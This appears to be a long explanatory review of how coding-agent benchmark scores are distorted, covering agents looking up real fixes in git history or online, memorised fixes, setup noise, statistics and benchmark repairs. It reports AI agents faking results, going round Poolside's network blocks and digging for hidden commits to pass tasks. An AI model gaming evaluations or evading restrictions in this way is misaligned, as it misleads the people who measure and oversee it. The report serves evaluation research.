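METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave most of the reading to AI models. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the models' analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, because the agents' own reasoning often swayed the models. The conclusion about motives depends partly on that analysis. OpenAI also limited the investigation mainly to the week of the attack, so it doesn't cover the earlier incidents in training.

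Agents at other companies have behaved this way too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in May 2026 in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results. Nobody has published the total number of runs those incidents came from, so their rate can't be calculated.

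## Experiments on whether answers were looked up or remembered

Luo and colleagues could not tell how much of the change in violation rates on SWE-Bench Pro came from the models and how much from what the agents could access in each group of runs. Running the same model on the same tasks twice, once with access to the answers and once without, can separate the two. This works for answers that an agent looks up during a run, but answers that a model remembers from training need different tests because the model has them in any environment.

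### How fixes end up in the environment

Git, the tool programmers use to record changes to a project, stores each saved version as a commit. Branches and tags are names that point to commits. To build a task, a benchmark's developers usually copy the whole project and move it back to the commit just before the fix. As Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), this does not delete the later commits. Other branches or tags may still lead to them, and even if the developers remove those names, git keeps the commits until a clean-up deletes them. The fix can therefore be in the agent's copy of the project as well as on the project's public website.

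In 2025 Jacob Kahn reported to the SWE-bench project that agents were reading later commits during evaluations. The maintainers had believed their setup code hid these commits. They released corrected environments and said the flaw had affected only a tiny share of runs, although they had no automatic way to check past runs.

Releasing a corrected benchmark does not fix copies that people have already downloaded. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model, first announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, they had used outdated environments in which the model could read later commits, and it scored 76.2% in the official ones. The difference of 26 out of 500 tasks moved the model from four points above Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 77.2%, to one point below it.

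The AI company Poolside noticed the same problem in a model it was training. The model's SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no similar jump on other benchmarks (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026, *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*). The model had been finding fixes in the project history. After Poolside removed the later commits, agents looked for the projects on GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives, other code-hosting sites and package registries, from which programmers download software libraries. Not all of these attempts succeeded.

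Poolside could not disconnect every task from the internet, because some tasks need it. One in Terminal-Bench requires the agent to download a video. What counts as cheating is also not always clear. In another Terminal-Bench task, on simulating how light travels through a scene, an agent found a well-known small program that had inspired the task but did not solve it. Adams and colleagues were reluctant to call this cheating, since good programmers also look for similar problems that somebody has already solved.

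### Cursor's experiment

Cursor measured how much lookups add to a score. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and the run but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the merged fix or the corrected file on the web, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's history. In 63% of the runs that passed, the agent had retrieved the fix. Scale AI's judges found violations at similar rates for two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

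Cursor then reran the benchmark under tighter conditions. It replaced each project's history with a single commit, restoring the history only for grading, and blocked network access except to an approved list of package registries. It did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

| Model | Benchmark | Standard setup | Restricted setup | Fall in points |
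|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro also changed by less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored almost three points higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard setup but more than four points lower in the restricted one.

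A pass that copies a fix is unearned, but the agent might have solved the task without copying. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 of the 731 tasks in the standard setup, and about 401 of those passes (63%) used a retrieved fix. If it could not have solved any of those 401 tasks by itself, its restricted score would have been about 32%. Its score fell by 14.1 points to 73%, a net loss of about 103 tasks. If the restriction changed nothing else, the model could pass roughly three quarters of the 401 tasks without looking up the answer.

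Jain concludes that newer models hack the benchmarks much more often than older ones. The Claude results fit this, but the GPT models had smaller gaps and no similar rise. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower effort settings, and 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. Higher effort means longer runs, which give an agent more time to search. Telling the model to keep working without stopping also led to more hacking attempts.

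Some clues came from the environment. One task concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The container had a newer version of jq installed, and the bug did not occur when the agent tried to reproduce it. The agent inferred that somebody had fixed the bug and began looking for the fix.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Composer, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from non-public code, giving Cursor's own CursorBench as an example. Evidence that public benchmarks are unreliable supports that recommendation. But Cursor's own model had the largest fall, and a company wouldn't invent that result to sell its model. The score differences also don't depend on the AI auditor, whose accuracy Jain doesn't report.

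### What else the restrictions removed

Some of the fall may have causes other than copied answers, because an agent without web access also loses documentation and discussions of similar errors. Cursor removed the project's earlier commits as well as its later ones, and programmers often read old commits to learn why code looks the way it does. The tiny change for Opus 4.6 suggests that these losses were small, but a newer model may have made better use of the same material.

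The restricted scores could also be too high, because package registries often hold later versions of the software the agent is trying to fix. Jain calls the network restriction a best-effort measure.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, provide a useful comparison. The team, at the chip company NVIDIA, ran three open models with and without network access on SWE-bench Multilingual and on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks whose developers describe them as original. They removed later commits from every environment, so this experiment changed only the network. Three AI judges also read each run and looked for four kinds of shortcut:

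- getting the project's later code, fixes or discussions from the internet;
- searching the local project history for later commits;
- writing code from a memory of the project's real fix;
- anything else, such as searching the disk for a newer copy of the software.

| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual, network on | Network off | DeepSWE, network on | Network off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 44.5% | 40.1% |
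| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 62.2% | 57.8% |

With the network on, the judges found that shortcuts had contributed to a pass in 36–72% of all runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, but only 3–8% on DeepSWE. Without network access, the models' scores fell by 9 to 13 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and by 1.5 to 4.4 on DeepSWE. If the tasks in both benchmarks need documentation about equally, losing ordinary help from the web lowers scores by a few points at most, and the DeepSWE drops are small enough to be chance. Most of the drop on SWE-bench Multilingual therefore probably happened because the models could no longer look up the answers.

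Ludwig and colleagues also tried leaving the network on and telling the agents to write an original solution. They ruled out using the project's public code, later commits and remembered fixes, and warned that breaking the rule would void the solution. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the share of runs with an attempted shortcut fell from 61–90% to 10–14%. The three scores were 73.4%, 75.3% and 76.9%, within about two points of the scores with the network off. But the agents were also told not to seek outside hints or information, so those that complied may have stopped reading documentation too.

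Poolside's shorter instruction reduced but did not eliminate hacking by its model. A benchmark that relies on an instruction alone gives an advantage to agents that ignore it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a stricter setup, with no network access and no history from after the original issue. Dan and colleagues also lock the network in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

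Gui tested what agents do when the environment contains no answer. The 20 tasks came from three large public projects: the Linux operating system, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Nine models attempted each task three times. The agents had no network access and could read files but not change them, and their copies of the projects contained no later commits.

Nearly every model still looked for the fix. Some agents searched branches that might hold later commits, then git's internal storage for commits that no name pointed to, and finally the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was supposed to fix a timing bug in Linux, and reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project and rewind it, and that the copy might still contain the fix. In another, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg had a fix for its bug and tried to download the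 corrected code. When that failed, it worked out a fix by studying the code.

The searches were more common on harder tasks. No model searched on two of the simplest, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label to an image format. Gui ranks difficulty by how much a model's reward varies between attempts, which picks out tasks that the model solves only sometimes. This measure is imperfect because a task the model never solves would show no variation. Hard tasks also tend to take longer, which gives an agent more opportunities to search, but Gui reports that the searches typically began after an honest attempt had stalled, which suggests that difficulty prompts them.

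Calling all of this cheating may be too harsh. The instructions Gui describes don't forbid looking for an existing fix, and a programmer with a broken copy of Linux would sensibly look for one. Some of the flagged actions, such as listing the computer's software folders, can be innocent. Gui accepts this for one FFmpeg task about a build failure, where every model looked at the installed packages.

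### Is searching a learned habit?

Gui attributes this habit to training. Developers train coding models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and whatever behaviour led to a reward is strengthened. The training tasks often come from public projects in the same way as SWE-bench's. If some of those tasks contained the fix, finding it would have earned a reward, and the model might keep searching for a fix even in tasks that don't contain one.

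The jump in Poolside's score during reinforcement learning is consistent with this. But Adams and colleagues don't say whether the training tasks leaked answers, so the model may have learned to explore more in general and then found the fixes in SWE-Bench Pro.

Models could also have picked up the habit from human programmers, whose discussions in the training data often advise checking whether a later version fixes a bug. The large effect of Ludwig and colleagues' instruction shows that the behaviour is not fixed, though people can override learned habits too. A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, leaving the fixes in for one and removing them for the other, and then compare how often each searches in a sealed environment. Gui compared only finished models, whose training differs in many other ways.

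The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are the hardest to reconcile. In Gui's experiment it did nothing suspicious, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. In Cursor's experiment the same model, at maximum effort, found the fix online in more than half of its runs. Perhaps it looks things up when the web is available but doesn't search git's storage. The difference could also come from the prompts, the effort setting or the read-only environment. Either way, a model that doesn't look up answers in a sealed environment may still do so in an open one. Gui did not test any GPT models because they were incompatible with the experiment's software.

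### Why sealing the environment leaves memory untouched

A model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Cutting off network access or deleting the project's history changes the environment but not the parameters, so the model can still use anything it remembers about the project, the bug and the fix.

Turning off network access may even make agents rely more on memory. In Ludwig and colleagues' experiments on SWE-bench Multilingual, the judges thought a remembered fix had helped in 13–21% of runs with the network on and 23–34% with it off.

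Those figures are shaky, because the judges had to infer from the agent's written reasoning whether it had remembered an answer. Two of the researchers checked 100 of Qwen's runs with the network off, where nearly all successful shortcuts came from memory. The judges found a successful shortcut in 30 runs and the researchers in 24, but only 12 runs were flagged by both. The totals are fairly close, but the researchers found no successful shortcut in 18 of the 30 runs the judges flagged.

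The instruction to write an original solution also told agents not to use remembered code. With the network off, it reduced the share of runs that appeared to succeed from memory to 4–9%, but scores stayed about the same, at 73.1%, 75.0% and 79.0%, compared with 71.2%, 75.1% and 76.9% without the instruction. The models may have been able to solve those tasks without remembering the fix, or they may have kept using their memories and stopped mentioning them, which could not be detected from the judges' verdicts or the scores.

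### Asking models to recite the fixes

One can also question a model directly. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the gold patch and up to 15 turns per task, in which it could vary its questions to draw out details. A judge model rated how much the questioned model revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

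All three models reproduced details of some tasks. In the most convincing example, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of a Django task about usernames. It described the bug and wrote the fix, including the exact new pattern for valid usernames. It could not have worked these out from the ID.

The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model quoted several lines of the astronomy library Astropy, along with the comment above them, word for word. But the fix deletes those lines, so they were in the project beforehand, and any agent working on the task could read them. The quotation shows that the model had learned Astropy's code. It is less clear that the model had learned the fix, because the question already mentioned stopping an automatic conversion and asked for the code that did it.

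A model can also remember useful information without remembering the fix. In another Django task, the tests unfairly require a new option called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this option around version 4.1, apparently remembered from the release notes. This gave the model an advantage.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so the experiment shows that memorisation happens but not how much it raises scores. The same method found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

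### Finding the right file without seeing the code

To estimate how widespread memorisation is, researchers have given models too little information to solve a task and compared their results on benchmark tasks and similar ones. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the text of an issue and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On issues from seven other popular Python projects, the best reported result was 53%.

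Issues that mention the file don't explain the gap. About 27% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified did so, compared with 26% of those from the other projects, and the gap remained when the researchers left these issues out.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared the models' results on SWE-bench Verified with their results on 500 issues from BeetleBox, another collection of bugs in public projects, and on recent issues from SWE-rebench. They gave the models the issue either alone or with a list of the project's files. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

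| Tasks | Issue only: all files right | Issue only: at least one right | With file list: all files right | With file list: at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 21% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 43% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 28% | 74% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the model did more than five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. That comparison is unfair if BeetleBox's fixes involve more files, as the large difference between BeetleBox's scores in the first two columns suggests. Naming at least one correct file is easier when there are more of them, so the second column should favour BeetleBox, but SWE-bench Verified is still 30 points ahead.

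The last column suggests what the models remembered. With a list of files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the January 2025 issues than on SWE-bench Verified, but without the list it did 38 points worse on the January issues. It could apparently tell which file an issue concerned in either set, but remembered the file names only for SWE-bench's projects. An agent in a normal run can learn a project's layout by listing the files, so remembering it saves some searching but doesn't provide the fix.

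In other tests, Liang and colleagues removed the functions that the fix changes from the relevant file and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the result that also appeared in the real corrected code (a token is a word or part of a word). For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on issues from other projects.

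The drop on newer issues from the same projects shows that general familiarity with those projects isn't the whole explanation. But it doesn't prove that the model memorised the fixes, because most of a corrected function is usually old code that had been public for years, and newer issues may involve newer code that the model had seen less often.

In another test, the models saw only the code just before where the fix begins and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of tasks, and the other seven models did so in 12–21%. Some of these matches could be lucky guesses, since about a third of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. Liang and colleagues did not run this test on other benchmarks, so there is no baseline for how often a model guesses such lines correctly.

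### How much memory adds to a score

None of these tests shows how many passes depend on memory. Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, argues that memorised answers can't explain the scores, because models scored close to zero when the benchmark first appeared. This is a good argument that a task can still be useful for testing after its fix is public, since the fixes were already online when Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks. But later models are larger and were trained after the benchmark and many discussions of it had been published. In the passage-completion test, the share of exact matches rose from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus.

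Anthropic took a more direct approach in the system card it published with Claude Mythos Preview. According to a web page titled *SWE-bench*, an AI auditor estimated how likely each patch was to have come from memory. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent solution would have. Anthropic then removed every task flagged for any of the models it compared. At the main threshold for flagging, this removed 8–15% of the tasks, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

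This is decent evidence that copied fixes don't account for most of the newer model's lead. It is less informative about either model's actual score, because both may have benefited from memory on the remaining tasks. The auditor can recognise a patch that resembles the original, but would probably miss one that the model wrote in its own way after remembering the cause of the bug or the option that the tests require.

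### Using issues that the model can't have seen

A model can't remember a fix written after its training ended. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench therefore regularly add tasks from recent issues. SWE-rebench collects them automatically, which makes frequent updates practical.

A lower score on new tasks doesn't prove that a model memorised the old ones, because the new tasks may be harder. Comparing two models can help distinguish these explanations. If model A's training ended in summer and model B's ended in winter, both could have seen the fixes for spring tasks, but only B could have seen the fixes for autumn tasks.

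| | Spring tasks | Autumn tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Model B | 72% | 62% | 10 points |

If the autumn tasks are harder, both models should do worse on them. In this invented example, A falls by 5 points more than B, which is a rough estimate of how much memory adds to A's score. The estimate assumes that the change in difficulty affects both models equally and that B remembers both sets about equally well. With 50 tasks, the size of SWE-rebench's September 2025 set, 5 points is two or three tasks, far too few to distinguish from chance.

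Once developers train a new model on data that includes the fixes, fresh tasks are no better protected against memorization than SWE-bench's. Even before then, an agent with web access can look up the public fix as soon as the maintainers merge it.

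## How much scores move with the setup and by chance

The same model can get different scores on the same tasks, partly by chance and partly because the scaffold, the computer's memory, the time limit and the network affect the result. Several studies have measured these effects by keeping the model fixed and changing one part of the setup.

### Changing the scaffold

Dan and colleagues ran three open models with three scaffolds on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't have that time limit.

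| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread (points, before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored almost the same with every scaffold. Only one of the six comparisons between scaffolds was statistically significant, a 1.7-point gap for Kimi K3 (p = 0.03). Six independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 17% of the time. Both models failed fewer than 5% of the tasks, so a scaffold had little room to make a difference. Inkling failed more tasks, and its score depended much more on the scaffold.

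Dan and colleagues also divided the variance in the 5,778 pass-or-fail outcomes by source. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7%, the scaffold for 0.3%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold for 0.4%. They attribute the remaining 65% to variation between runs on the same task. But they counted only one attempt per task for each pairing of model and scaffold, so the 65% also includes variation from tasks that one model reliably solves and another reliably fails, and pure chance may account for much less.

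Averaged over the three models, the score was three points higher with OpenCode (95.2%) than with Pi (92.2%). The scaffold can make this difference while accounting for only 0.3% of the variance in single outcomes because most of that variance averages out over 642 tasks.

The choice of scaffold can change scores far more than this. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 ten times on SWE-bench Verified with each of two scaffolds. The model averaged 63.5% with a minimal scaffold they had written and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, which has more features.

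### Memory, time and steps

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six limits on computing resources. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the resources the benchmark recommends, even for a moment. At that setting, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of runs. Tripling the limit reduced them to 2.1% but did not clearly raise the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway.

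Removing the limit reduced errors by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. The total gain over the strictest setting was 6 points. With more memory, agents could use methods that had previously been impossible. In one task about fitting a statistical model, some agents start by installing a large collection of data-science software. Under strict limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, while an agent that writes the calculation from scratch can still pass. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

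Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources a container is guaranteed and the higher limit at which the system stops the container. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points until setups are documented and matched.

Time limits affect slower agents most. In the main SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiments, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the 50-minute limit. The patch was already good enough to pass in 65 of them, so more time could have added at most 13 tasks, or 2 points.

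Infrastructure problems can also leave some tasks out of the score. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for this reason. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

Desktop benchmarks usually limit the number of steps. The OSWorld-Verified results that Yutori reproduces include several models that were run once at each of three step limits.

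| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower with 15 steps than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did with 50, so a reader who ignored the step limits could rank them in the wrong order. Extra steps help only if the agent uses them, and most runs of the agent in *OS-Symphony* (2026), successful or not, ended within 15 steps. The paper also notes that most agents declare failure automatically when they reach the limit, so they can pass OSWorld's impossible tasks by running out of steps.

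On longer tasks, a limit of 100 steps can lower an agent's score slightly or substantially. Kimi K2.6's score on *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, rose from 17.0% with a limit of 25 steps to 34.3% with 100, but only to 35.7% with 300. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long web tasks, with a model as judge. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% with a limit of 100 steps, which it reached on 39% of the tasks, and scored much higher with 200. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps per task, so a limit of 100 would cut many of its runs short.

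The same step limit can also allow different amounts of work. Jang and colleagues count each call to the model as one step. GPT-5.4 averages two actions per call and Claude Opus 4.6 takes exactly one, so GPT-5.4 can take about twice as many actions in 100 steps.

### Unreliable websites

WebArena's self-hosted sites are more dependable than the real web. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) simulated faults on 660 WebArena tasks with a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent and the websites and can alter it. Without faults, an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded on 12.4% of the tasks. Network errors reduced this to 3.7% and server errors to 5.3%. With these errors, the agent tended to give up early, after about three steps on average instead of 12.6. Some of its remaining passes may therefore have been on WebArena's impossible tasks, where giving up is the right answer.

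An instruction to refresh the page after an error raised the scores to 7.1% and 9.0%. On WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites, network errors lowered another GPT-4o agent's score from 42% to 2%, and the same instruction brought it back to 41%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer agents may not need to be told to refresh a page.

The experiment measures how much a fault lowers an agent's success rate, but not how often faults happen. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a working site and 24% of the time after a network error, the same 70% relative fall as on WebArena. If errors affected 5% of its runs, its score would drop by 2.8 points. An unnoticed network problem during a benchmark run could therefore lower an agent's score by as much as the gap between many agents on a leaderboard.

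### Error bars and paired comparisons

Even with identical setups, a score is only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. If an agent passes a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an agent that passes 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error of the pass rate is 1.8 points. If two such agents' results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 2.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 points.

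The formula assumes the tasks are unrelated. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. WebArena has a similar problem because its 812 tasks come from 241 templates. If tasks from the same template always passed or failed together, and each template had the same number of tasks, the standard error at a 50% pass rate would be 3.2 points instead of 1.8.

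Independence between the two agents is also unrealistic when they attempt the same tasks, but this makes the margin too wide. Both agents usually pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, and those tasks provide no information about which agent is better. A paired comparison uses only the tasks on which the results differ. If agent A alone passes $b$ tasks and agent B alone passes $c$, the difference between their scores is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

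$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

In the scaffold study, Inkling solved 66 tasks with OpenCode that it didn't solve with Pi, and 18 with Pi that it didn't solve with OpenCode. The net difference of 48 tasks puts OpenCode 7.5 points ahead, with a 95% margin of error of 2.7 points. Treating the two scores as independent would widen the margin to about 3.6 points.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that on SWE-bench Verified, the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. Pairing therefore reduces the 5-point margin in the earlier example to about 3.5 points.

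Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from agents behaving differently from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and sampling settings, running each ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely next token, didn't remove the variation. In one Django task, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. In one run, the agent then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole folder and solved the task.

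With the typical variation found between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply only to a comparison on the same 500 tasks. More runs on those tasks can't show whether the better agent would also do better on different ones.

Most OSWorld-Verified entries, including the top ones, come from a single run. The leaderboard lists their standard deviation as 0.0, but one run can't show how much a score varies.

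### At least one success, or success every time

An agent's average score can stay stable while the tasks it solves change from run to run. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. GPT-4 solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks in each run, but 32.7% in at least one of the six.

Two measures describe this variation. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench because a customer-service agent has to work reliably, not just occasionally. If an agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the benchmark has $N$ tasks, then

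$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k.$$

With $k = 1$, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary average score. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both agents average 50%. The first also scores 50% on pass@5 and pass^5, but the second scores 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5.

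Real agents fall between these extremes. The first two rows below come from Bjarnason and colleagues. The third comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability*, in which Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, and checked the final database.

| Agent | $k$ | Average score | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
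| Devstral-2 with the minimal scaffold, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, business tasks | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

A programmer who can test several patches and keep the best one may care most about pass@k. Someone who lets an agent change bookings unsupervised needs a high pass^k. The choice of metric can greatly change the gap between two models. On the business tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and Kimi K3 57.4%, a gap of 9 points, but on pass^20 they scored 47.5% and 17.6%, a gap of 30 points.

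Checker errors also affect the two measures differently. If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad attempts, an agent that can't do a task has a 64% chance of at least one pass in 20 tries. If it wrongly rejects 1% of good attempts, a perfect agent will fail to get 20 passes in a row on 18% of tasks. Both calculations assume independent errors. A checker that makes the same mistake every time on a given task will distort the measures less.

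Inconsistent grading can make a reliable agent look unreliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring reliability, partly because it grades agents by comparing databases, which involves no subjective judgement. Some of the variation in scores still comes from the simulated customer.

### What a reported score must state

Two scores are comparable only if readers can check that the conditions matched. A report should therefore give:

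- the model, its reasoning-effort setting, and the scaffold and its version;
- the version of the benchmark and the number of tasks attempted;
- the guaranteed computing resources and the limit at which the system stops a container;
- the time and step limits, and what counts as a step;
- which parts of the network the agent could reach;
- the number of runs, the measure used, and any rule for repeating failed runs;
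- the standard error and, ideally, the result on every task, so that others can make paired comparisons.

Scores can depend on the rule for repeating runs, which is easy to overlook. In the scaffold study, Dan and colleagues reran an attempt once if it ran out of time or crashed without passing. They applied this rule to all nine combinations, so it was fair within the study, but a team that allowed no reruns could get lower scores from the same agents.

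## What changes when a benchmark is repaired

A score also depends on which version of the benchmark the agent attempted. Since 2025, the maintainers of several leading benchmarks have repaired their tasks and checkers. Comparing scores from before and after a repair gives some idea of how much the old faults affected them.

A repair can raise one agent's score and lower another's. If it lowers the false-fail rate by $\delta_f$ and the false-pass rate by $\delta_g$, the earlier formula for the observed rate implies that a score changes by

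$$p\,\delta_f - (1-p)\,\delta_g.$$

Suppose a repair reduces the share of correct runs marked as fails by 10 percentage points and the share of incorrect runs marked as passes by 5. The score of an agent that correctly completes 80% of the tasks rises by 7 points, while the score of an agent that correctly completes 30% falls by half a point.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran 19 agents on both versions. Judging by the pass rates on the repaired tasks, scores rose by about 4 points on average, though the two weakest agents scored lower. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking.

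Five tasks produced most of the rise. One asks for a single file that works as both a C program and a Python program, and its pass rate went from 5% to 80% after a change to the tests. Pass rates fell on a few other tasks. On a typesetting task, a broken environment had left the checker without the comparison data it needed, so it accepted bad output. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

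### How Scale AI repaired SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks broken. Three months later, in October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2, which has 642 of the original 731 public tasks. Dan and colleagues describe several rounds of repair. The most thorough round began with two audits by AI models.

In the artifact audit, a model compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution without running anything. After a person reviewed the results, this audit flagged 161 tasks. In the failure audit, the team ran four combinations of model and scaffold on every task, and a model judged whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the artifact audit had missed. Some faults become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

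Twenty-three software engineers then spent 404 hours on the 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks. In 26 of those, the audit had wrongly flagged the instruction for giving away part of the solution.

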